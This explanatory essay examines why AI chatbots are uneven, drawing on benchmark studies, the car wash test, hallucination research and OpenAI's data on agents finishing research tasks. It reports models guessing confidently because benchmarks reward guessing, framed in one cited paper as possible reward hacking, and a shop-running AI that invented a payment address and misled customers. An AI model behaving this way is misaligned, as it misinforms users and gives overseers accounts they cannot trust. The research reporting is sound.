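Peak ability has risen fast. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath early in 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent a few months later, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. By September, OpenAI had reported 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

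Rabanser and colleagues found no comparable improvement in reliability. Over 24 months of releases, their overall score, which averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. This is the best evidence that reliability has lagged behind, but it covers only two benchmarks and one way of running the agents on each. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also predate the GPT-6 generation, which made large gains elsewhere.

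Google's report of significant progress on *Humanity's First Exam* in six months does not necessarily contradict this, because the two measure different things. A model that goes from always failing a question to always getting it right improves its family pass^4, but its consistency score stays the same. Google's comparison probably also overstates the improvement, because the researchers chose questions that models from the spring had failed. The exam therefore includes those models' particular weaknesses, which later models may not share.

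Improvements in reliability on easy questions are also harder to see. The best models already solve every family at least once, so pass@4 cannot rise, and further progress can show up only in the strict score. Going from 97.8 to 99 percent on a single attempt would cut wrong answers by more than half, though the gain looks trivial next to the jump on FrontierMath. If mistakes were independent, a model would need to be right 99.94 percent of the time to get all sixteen answers right in 99 percent of families.

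*Humanity's First Exam* also doesn't test how well a chatbot handles unclear requests, because each question has one clearly stated task and one right answer. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that Astra, the exam's top scorer, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants, a problem he had thought was solved. His evidence is his own use and other people's mostly negative comments, which is weaker than a controlled test.

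## Why do chatbots answer brilliantly and then foolishly, and will that pass?

Researchers trace contrasts like Astra's to several causes, including which tasks companies choose for training, how models take in text and pictures, and how people grade their answers. These causes can operate at the same time. Some should fade as models improve, but others could persist through many generations of chatbots.

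### A model that fails only the easy puzzles

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (2026), the science writer Aatish Bhatia trained a small language model that is both brilliant and foolish at the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame with one empty square until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence in a language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for a solved board. Each sentence begins with the 16 squares of the scrambled board and then lists the tiles in the order they move.

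Bhatia trained a network of the kind behind ChatGPT to predict the next token in a conventional program's solutions to a million randomly scrambled boards. Before training, the network made random and mostly impossible moves. Afterwards it solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, 2,996 of them with exactly the moves the program would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

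Bhatia then gave the network a board one move from the solution. It made a few wrong moves and lost by trying to move a stuck tile. It did the same on a board that was already in order. The network assigned its first mistakes a probability of more than 97 percent, so its confidence did not help identify them.

The training explains this. Most random boards need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million needs 20 or fewer, so a million random boards would probably include none. Every training solution passed through a board one move from the end, and the network almost always finished such games correctly. But it had seen those boards only after many other moves, never at the start. Nobody could have distinguished what it had learned from a real grasp of the puzzle by testing it on random boards.

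Bhatia could presumably fix the network by adding easy boards to its training. A chatbot's training is also far broader than a million puzzles, so fewer questions fall outside it. But developers have to know what is missing before they can add it, and human intuition is a poor guide to that. Anyone who could solve the hard boards would find the easy ones trivial, so few people would think to test the network on them.

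### Skills that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning lets companies give chatbots extra practice at chosen tasks. It is easiest where a computer can check the result, and Andrej Karpathy thinks this is the main reason chatbots are so uneven. Automatic tests can grade millions of attempts at a programming problem, but no such test exists for advice on a family quarrel. Developers have to use human ratings, which are slow and inconsistent, or another model's ratings, which reward whatever that model scores highly. According to The Decoder, Karpathy therefore expects slower gains in areas such as writing and consulting.

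The speed-up of 2024 supports him, because it appeared mainly on mathematics and programming benchmarks. But WeirdML's steady trend shows that an automatic score isn't enough, and the car wash and coffee mug questions have definite answers too. Someone also has to write the practice tasks, and companies write them for work that customers pay for.

If this is the cause, the gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks will keep growing unless developers find a way to check everything, or unless skill learned on proofs and programs carries over to uncheckable tasks. Rumours of a "universal verifier" at OpenAI circulated in the summer of 2025, but The Decoder reported the following spring that nothing concrete had appeared. Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" worlds differ in how far the skill carries over, and benchmark scores have not settled that question.

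### The car wash

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four leading chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to each model ten times. Five models answered correctly every time, 15 sometimes and 33 never. Of the people asked the same question, 71.5 percent chose driving, and some of the others may have thought it was about whether such a short drive is worth the trouble.

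Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated which words led models astray. They used open models, whose probabilities anyone can read, and calculated a score for each version of the question:

score = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A score of 0 means the model gives the two answers equal probability. In the first version of the study, all six models gave walking the higher probability, with scores from 2.2 to 13.8. At 2.2, walking is nine times as probable as driving, and at 13.8, about a million times. The researchers then altered one part of the question at a time. Changing the distance moved the score 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the goal of washing the car.

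Those ratios are not very reliable. The revised study, which tested seven models, found ratios of 1.2 to 19 with another test method and presents them only as a sign of the general pattern. The ratios are unreliable partly because they are calculated by dividing by the effect of the goal, which was close to zero and varied sixfold with the wording, so a small change in that effect changes the ratio greatly.

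Another experiment in the same study gives firmer evidence. Li and colleagues varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Someone who understood the question would always drive to the car wash, but the models switched from recommending walking to recommending driving somewhere between 800 metres and 3 kilometres, much as they did for the coffee shop. Their answers depended mainly on the distance, and the goal shifted the switching point only a little.

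Chatbots can give foolish answers even when they seem to have the relevant knowledge, such as that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions that hide something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among numbers and practical details. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the problem and refused to go along with it 54.8 percent of the time, and eight models managed less than 30 percent. Two models usually carried on with the impossible plan even after pointing out what was wrong with it. When asked about the same facts without the surrounding task, the models usually had the relevant knowledge. The test overstates how often chatbots fail this way in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote questions until a strong model failed them.

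If a chatbot already has the knowledge, a prompt might bring it out. Jo (2026) found in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered the car wash question correctly when asked plainly, but did so in 17 of 20 attempts when it first had to write down the task. It answered correctly whenever it wrote that the car had to get to the car wash, and incorrectly when it wrote about getting the person there. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports that the newer Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 100 of 100 attempts with the same technique, but at most 30 percent of the time when the technique was placed inside the long instructions of a commercial product.

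A correct answer doesn't prove that the model took the car into account. Li and colleagues paired each question with a version that removed the hidden requirement, for example by changing the purpose of the trip to buying a car wash gift card. Twelve of 14 models did worse on the altered questions. A later test ran ten models on 100 scenarios that human raters had checked. The models usually respected a hidden requirement, but they also acted as if there were one in roughly a quarter of the cases where there wasn't. They still did worst when the requirement was that some object be present. On average, the models chose driving only 46 percent of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

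Longer reasoning and better training ought to help, because knowledge that a model has but doesn't use should be easier to bring out than knowledge it lacks. But training could also teach a model new shortcuts, which makes any prediction harder. When Li and colleagues told the model Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions first, its overall score rose from 51.2 to 57.8 percent, but that gain hid a drop from 66.9 to 57.0 percent on the questions that really had a hidden requirement.

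### Why chatbots make things up

Chatbots sometimes confidently invent dates, quotations or references, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations have ordinary statistical causes and would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Kalai and colleagues link a language model's false answers to its ability to tell true statements from false ones. Any model can be used to judge statements by counting one as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that rarely wrote falsehoods would judge well. If the training text gives no way to tell the true statements of some kind from the false ones, the model must misjudge some of them, and so it must also write some falsehoods. They prove that, apart from small corrections, the share of a model's answers that are false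 is at least twice the share of statements it would misjudge, when half of those it judges are true.

Birthdays are the clearest case, because no pattern links a person's name to a date. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new to the model, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has learned to predict the text well should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models seldom break rules such as subject-verb agreement, because examples of them appear throughout the text.

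A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Most benchmarks discourage that. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, takes *c* points off for a wrong one and gives nothing for "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right can expect a guess to earn

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

which is more than nothing whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, any guess is worth making, even a birthday with one chance in 365. With a penalty of 1 a guess pays only above 50 percent confidence, and with a penalty of 3 only above 75 percent. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students facing a hard exam. Companies train and choose models by their scores on tests without a penalty, so they end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues developed the argument in *Nature* in May 2026, under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes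 hallucinations*.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found the behaviour the argument predicts when it removed a necessary detail from questions and gave them to five models. Each model asked for the missing detail in about a third of cases and guessed in the rest without mentioning it. The guesses failed more often than answers to the complete questions did. Nobody has settled how much of this comes from the incentive and how much from ignorance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but have no experiment that separates them.

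Invented facts therefore won't disappear just because average scores rise, since guessing helps to raise those scores. They should become rarer if chatbots look facts up and if benchmarks start to take off points for wrong answers. But on tests that still score a wrong answer the same as no answer, a model that admits it doesn't know will look weaker than rivals that keep guessing.

### Letters, pictures and Moravec's paradox

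Some foolish answers occur because the network doesn't receive the letters in a word. It receives one or more tokens, which it handles as numbers, and can learn how a token is spelled only from text that spells it out. Kalai and colleagues describe asking models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, and other models went as high as seven. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, correctly answered one because it wrote the word out letter by letter and then counted. Longer reasoning should therefore remove most such blunders.

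Pictures are harder to deal with. Most models cut a picture into small squares and turn each square into a list of numbers, and if a detail is lost in that step, reasoning can't recover it. This fits the finding from *Humanity's First Exam* that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

In 1988, Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to give computers high-level reasoning than basic perception, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined those abilities until they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

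Training on text probably makes chatbots' abilities more uneven. People write at length about what they find difficult and rarely about what everyone can do, so the internet has many worked proofs but few explanations of why you need to bring your car to the car wash. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) make a similar but more general argument in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. They think AI is uneven because its training is missing a signal for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. These include common sense, flexible thinking, and the ability to judge one's own thinking. They also find that current benchmarks mostly measure abilities AI has already mastered, so companies have little reason to notice what is missing.

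Moravec's paradox describes a tendency, and AI now does many perceptual tasks well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that AI had matched people on long-standing benchmarks for recognising images and speech. The paradox is now a better guide to where progress comes late than to where it stops. Chatbots' scores on reading clocks have risen quickly from a very low level, and companies can generate millions of clock pictures labelled with the correct time.

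### Lessons that don't last

A person who walks to the car wash without the car will remember the mistake, but a chatbot that gives the wrong answer will usually give the next user the same one, because its network doesn't change between conversations. Mineault and colleagues also list lifelong learning and memory for events among the missing functions.

Failures therefore last until a new version comes out, and the company can be sure of fixing only those it knows about. Famous failures get attention. After the car wash question spread, later models may have learned the answer from discussions of it, and Li and colleagues warn that this could make the newer models' scores too high. A failure that only one accountant encounters may survive several releases. Saved notes help only a little, as in Epoch AI's board game. If developers found a way for models to learn safely on the job, this cause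 of unevenness would disappear, and probably much of the unevenness with it, since each copy could correct its own weak spots.

### Old models and free ones

Part of the contrast comes from comparing different models. According to The Decoder, Karpathy divides people who argue about AI into two groups. One has used the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, which in spring 2026 ran on an older model, and remembers silly mistakes. The other uses the strongest models with professional tools and watches them restructure whole programs in an hour. Both describe their own experience accurately. Mowshowitz adds in *The Three AI Pills* that many people judge AI by memories that are years old.

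This explains much of the disagreement between users but not the unevenness within a single model. Mowshowitz's complaint was about Astra, one of the strongest models available, and the strongest models still miscount mugs. As long as companies offer most of the public cheaper models, the public will see more foolish answers than specialists do, though each year's free model is better than the last.

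### What the mathematical models prove

Three papers from 2026 try to explain jaggedness formally. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats questions as points along a line. The model knows the answers at scattered points and estimates everything between them. At a question *x* that lies between two known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*)/(*b* − *a*)

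The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length.

Gans, an economist, compares a chatbot's uneven abilities to a bridge that rests on unevenly spaced pylons. If spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80 percent of the journey on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Similarly, users run into a model's weak areas more often than a count of those areas suggests.

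If the number of pylons doubles, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the long ones are still four times as long as the short ones and still take up 80 percent of the walk. Gans proves that, in general, the error never rises at any question as knowledge becomes denser, but the gaps stay equally uneven relative to their average. So progress alone leaves a model just as jagged in proportion.

This result supports lasting jaggedness less strongly than it may appear to. In the example, the worst error falls from 2 to 1. A user who can tolerate an error of 1 could trust only the short spans before but can trust the whole bridge afterwards, even though its proportions are the same. The proof also assumes that new knowledge is added at random. A company that finds and fills the widest gaps would make the model smoother, while one that keeps adding knowledge where it is easy to check would make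 it more jagged.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) expresses Karpathy's idea mathematically. It treats training as a fixed total of adjustments divided among skills. If the division stays uneven, the gains will be uneven, and giving more to one skill leaves less for the others unless the skills share machinery. Uneven gains follow almost directly from the assumptions, which include that no adjustment harms a relevant skill and that each skill improves roughly in line with its share. Shu and Wei ran no experiments, but they make testable predictions. For example, how concentrated the adjustments are early in training should predict later jaggedness better than network size does.

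Tsiokos (2026) ran experiments on very small networks in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* In each round, a network received four weights distributed over five slots. The total weight in the first slot could turn a hidden switch on or off, and the switch set the odds of what came next. The network had to predict those odds, so it needed the total in the first slot but not the totals in the other four.

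Tsiokos then tested whether a simple classifier could read the totals from the network's internal numbers. It recovered the first total 97 to 98 percent of the time, but the others only 5 to 10 percent of the time. The network had learned the part of adding up that its task required and very little else. Its average error was tiny, but on specially built sequences its worst predictions were off by about 0.25, the full difference between the odds with the switch on and off. Errors also clustered around totals close to the cut-off values. Supplying the exact totals removed most misreadings, but some failures remained that Tsiokos can't explain. Whether large models behave the same way is unknown. If they do, a model that succeeds at an advanced task may have learned only as much of the underlying basic skill as that task needs.

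### Will the gaps close?

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6, and concludes that AI will at some point be more intelligent than people. By this reasoning, chatbots' weakest abilities improve along with the rest, so they will pass the human level too, only later. Winsome Marketing attributes a similar view to the writer Tomas Pueyo, who argued that once AI has surpassed people everywhere else, it hardly matters whether it can run a vending machine.

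History supports the view that these failures will pass. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that many prominent claims about what people can do and AI can't soon proved false. In a recent case, models learned to play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 within months. Mowshowitz thinks people repeatedly find a detail that AI handles badly and wrongly presume that nobody will fix it.

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist to whom Alexander was replying, objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises. As Alexander quotes him, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and observation and experiment limit what it can know. The historical record is incomplete, because it includes only gaps that someone noticed and turned into a test, and a test gives companies a target. Alexander's argument also depends on the weak spots improving fast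 enough to matter, but one skill can barely improve for years while the general level rises.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who co-authored the Boston Consulting Group experiment, expects jaggedness to persist. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick (2025) argues that one weak skill can prevent AI from doing a whole job. If AI does nine steps of a ten-step task perfectly but can't do the tenth, someone still has to be there to do it. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner gives the example of a small shop that an AI system ran for Anthropic's staff. The system sometimes told customers to send payments to an address it had made up, sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost, and told a customer it would be waiting by the store in a navy blazer and a red tie. These were simple mistakes, but any of them could ruin an otherwise well-run business.

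The best answer to Mollick comes from his own essay. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes for the one problem that holds back a whole system, and says that solving it can make a category of abilities possible at once. Companies concentrate on such problems because so much money depends on them. Bottlenecks may therefore make progress come in jumps, with AI looking useless for a job for a long time and then suddenly improving, without making any particular gap permanent.

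Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the Princeton study of agents' reliability, have a different reason for expecting the gaps to last. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues who expect much faster change wrote that they expected rare and varied errors to keep AI out of work that demands very high reliability until at least 2029.

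The gap between chatbots' performance on checkable work and on open-ended work can widen even while they improve at both. If a model's score on checkable work rises from 40 to 95 and its score on open-ended work rises from 30 to 60, the gap grows from 10 points to 35, but its open-ended score has doubled. The evidence for the gap is also weaker than the evidence for progress on proofs and programs. The gap is supposed to exist because nobody can reliably score open-ended work, which also makes it hard to tell slow progress from progress that is hard to see. Some open-ended work can also become checkable. Mathematicians once had to read a proof to judge it, but the program Lean now checks proofs that no person could read in full.

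Another argument that chatbots will stay erratic comes from an older tradition in AI, in which people write knowledge down as explicit facts and rules for a program to consult. A program given the goal of the 15 puzzle in this form would stop at once on a finished board. Bhatia's network has no explicit statement of the goal, only learned patterns that usually lead to the same result, and on this view more practice won't supply one. However, nobody has managed to write down the millions of small rules that govern everyday life, whereas language models pick up most of them from text. In the car wash experiments, the models mostly had the relevant rule but failed to use it, and writing rules down doesn't settle which one to apply.

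### Better than people and still jagged

A system that beat people at everything could still look jagged on the jaggedness index if some of its leads were much larger than others. Jaggedness therefore doesn't always mean weakness, though both sides tend to assume it does. People would look jagged too if they were measured against a calculator, since they can fold laundry but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads.

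On this view, jaggedness may never pass, because nothing in the way companies build models pushes them towards the human mixture of strengths. But models could stop falling below people in their weak areas. The record is encouraging, since the best models now outperform the people they were compared with on most of the tests described earlier.

The difference in where chatbots and people make mistakes still causes problems, however. People check work most carefully where the task looks hard. They read the difficult clause of a contract twice and skim the address. If a chatbot makes fewer mistakes than a lawyer but makes them in the address, the reader will miss more of them, much as the consultants missed GPT-4's wrong answer. Reviewers can learn a new pattern of errors, but Gans's model suggests that learning where a system is reliable takes a long time when there are many kinds of task,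 and a new release may move the weak spots before reviewers have finished learning them.

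## Do test scores carry over to real work?

METR estimated in November that the best public models have a 50% chance of completing test tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. To find out whether chatbots are improving as quickly at ordinary work, someone has to record how often they succeed at it. The most detailed record comes from OpenAI, which has been counting how often agents finish the tasks its own researchers give them.

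### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI has published two sets of estimates and explained its method with the first, in September 2026. An AI agent judges which of the tasks that researchers delegated were successful, and OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken. It leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI's figures are rougher than METR's, but they come from work that researchers wanted done.

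The second set came out in November, after OpenAI had revised the method. OpenAI estimated that agents working alone completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, their estimated success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. These are large gains for seven months, but the agents still failed at most tasks in both groups.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table includes OpenAI's own examples and two figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

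| Task | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Monitoring a training run largely means noticing when something goes wrong. Code for running finished models has to fit into a large existing system and run fast on expensive chips, which probably explains some of the difference. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

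OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may have come from staff changing which tasks they hand over. Success rates in the table vary enough that this effect could be large. For example, if agents' success rates stayed at 79 percent on monitoring tasks and 25 percent on the coding tasks in the last row, increasing monitoring from one fifth to three fifths of these tasks would raise the overall success rate from 36 to 57 percent.

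The mix could also have shifted toward harder work, since researchers may trust agents with more as they improve. That would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI's September report found that staff were delegating more long and high-level tasks, which supports this. But it also found especially notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work at which agents do best. OpenAI measured that growth in tokens, over tasks of all lengths, so it may not apply to the two-to-four-hour group. Without success rates for a fixed mix of tasks, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise from 23 to 46 percent is due to better models.

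The success rates may also be too high or too low. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, and a classifier that missed them would count the task as a success. But some tasks were ambiguous or impossible, and a person would have failed at those too. OpenAI has no human baseline for this work, so readers can't tell from the 46 percent whether a colleague with the same brief instructions would have done better.

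### Why agents that often fail are still useful

An agent that fails half the time can still save its user time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours and a failed attempt is worthless. At October's 46 percent success rate, delegating the task saves an average of 83 minutes, before subtracting the time spent writing instructions and checking the result. At March's 23 percent, it saved 41 minutes. A researcher who needed an hour for the instructions and checking would have lost time by delegating in March and saved time in October.

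Thresholds like this one may help explain why use grew much faster than success. Infobae (2026) reports that in October agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's public prices, up from $1,500 in September.

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These are hypothetical choices by people whose company sells the agents, though they are consistent with the growth in use. The same researchers complained that agents produced "AI slop"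 that needed close review.

### How far behind the benchmarks?

OpenAI's agents did worse than one would expect of a model with a 27-hour time horizon. If success fell with task length as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, such a model would complete about 78 percent of three-hour tasks and 71 percent of six-hour ones. OpenAI's agents completed 46 and 35 percent of tasks of roughly those lengths.

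METR's formula can also convert OpenAI's percentages into a rough time horizon. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, the 50 percent horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The October figure is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours.

Part of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI measure task length using different people. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know their own code, 2.2 hours could correspond to a much longer task on METR's scale. OpenAI has not given enough detail about its estimates to convert them.

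Real work also comes with worse instructions. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals can change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. In OpenAI's case, the agent has to guess what the researcher meant, and Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra surprisingly bad at this.

An earlier OpenAI benchmark, GDPval, gives some evidence that instructions matter outside programming. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes how professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks from 44 occupations, such as a report to a police chief on buying new rifles. Other experts compared the work of models and people without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, came close to matching the professionals. Models did best when they were given the brief, the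 data and the formatting rules, and worse in occupations that depend on long-term relationships or on working out what a client really wants. Current models are much stronger, but employers still have to supply the context that models lack.

### Is the gap growing?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance is widening, so benchmarks exaggerate how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is. If the gap were constant, AI would improve at the same speed on benchmarks and in real work.

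Naam uses the companies' own data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time, and gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure would be lower without its allowance for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

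The benchmark side of that comparison is extrapolated using the rough rule that five points on the Epoch index double the horizon. If the rule fails for newer models, some of the 33-fold gap comes from the conversion. If OpenAI's data also count the time of people who know the project, that difference could explain up to a factor of ten, leaving a gap of as little as about threefold.

Even if the 33-fold gap is real, closing it would take only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. Naam accepts this reasoning and adds that a hundredfold gap would take only seven doublings to close. His argument about speed therefore depends on how the gap has changed. He finds that between June and October, the 80 percent task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the benchmark extrapolations had predicted.

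OpenAI's published percentages give Naam some support. The rough 50 percent horizon rose from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, doubling about every five months. It grew 2.6-fold, compared with nearly fourfold at METR's pace, so the gap with benchmarks widened by about half. By the same calculation, the 80 percent horizon was about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a change too small to distinguish from none. If the 80 percent horizon on benchmarks kept to METR's pace, the gap at that level roughly tripled.

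The results at the two success rates differ so much because the agents improved most on long tasks. Their odds of success rose about 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours and 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours. This flattens the curve of success rate against task length, so its 80 percent point moves very little, as METR explained when the same thing happened with Claude Opus 4.5. The 80 percent figures are also weaker evidence, because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. Rounding in the percentages alone could shift each figure by several minutes.

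Taken at face value, a doubling every five months would make horizons more than five times as long each year. That is still faster than the seven-month doubling METR first reported for benchmarks in 2025. Models have also improved at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR rated models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests of AI systems, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, although METR found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

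Naam's claim that benchmarks overstate what agents can do unaided inside AI companies is well supported. His claim about growth is plausible, but it depends on a few months of data from one company, since Google has published figures for only one period. How fast an employer sees agents improve depends on how it uses them. A researcher who reviews all of an agent's work can benefit once the agent succeeds half the time, and by that standard progress has been quick. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs it to succeed at least 80 percent of the time, and at OpenAI the tasks that agents finish that reliably seem to have got only slightly longer.

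### From finished tasks to finished products

Employees can complete more tasks without their employer producing more of what it sells. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with the help of AI. Pull requests per developer doubled. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it goes in. The share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was not obviously worse.

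The study is good evidence that programmers can produce far more code with AI without a surge in visible failures. It is weaker evidence that the extra code is valuable. Programmers ordered to double their output have a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, and a useless change that breaks nothing may stay in the program for years. The firm's order also makes it hard to separate the effect of the AI from that of the pressure.

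MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a project that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go, offers one way to reconcile these numbers. At the top of the range, programmers were 2.8 times as active but released only 1.3 times as much software. These figures would fit if AI sped up only the coding and coding made up 36 percent of the work behind a release, with the rest going to tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and testing them. Alternatively, some of the extra activity may be waste, or releases may have become larger, which a count of releases would miss.

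Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of predictions of sudden change, sees the same pattern across the software industry. He writes that many companies now have AI write almost all their code, yet they ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. He also mentions problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout. He expects the same in other office work. In his view, AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, but people still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which limits how fast the whole job gets done.

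Narayanan also warns about research. Individual scientists have become more productive while their collective progress has, by most measures, been slowing. Productivity gains are visible immediately, but it may take years to tell whether they led to progress. AI could make this slowdown worse if everyone consults similar models and their ideas become more alike, though Narayanan thinks it is too early to know whether that will harm companies that rely on AI for research.

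OpenAI's staff also say that people supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae, the researchers credited people with every central idea they identified for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, and said that models had helped to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, the pretraining researchers worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One of them said that their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The part that people do, which limits how fast the work goes, may therefore be shrinking, although the researchers on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

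### When tests make models look worse than they are

Benchmarks don't always overstate how well models do real work. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a proposed code change by whether the project's maintainer would accept it into the program. This is a harder standard than passing automatic tests, since working code can still be hard to read or maintain. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in November. That score is more useful to an employer than a near-perfect score on an easier test, because somebody has to accept the code before it can be used.

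In February 2026, OpenAI judged that SWE-bench Verified, an older programming benchmark, had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which tends to raise scores, but many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. The two errors don't cancel out, because a model that has memorised a problem may also have learned the particular solution that the test expects.

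Wrong answer keys become more of a problem as models overtake the people who write them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Astra got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. Graders had at first marked several of those answers wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions. Each of those errors, if left uncorrected, would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points.

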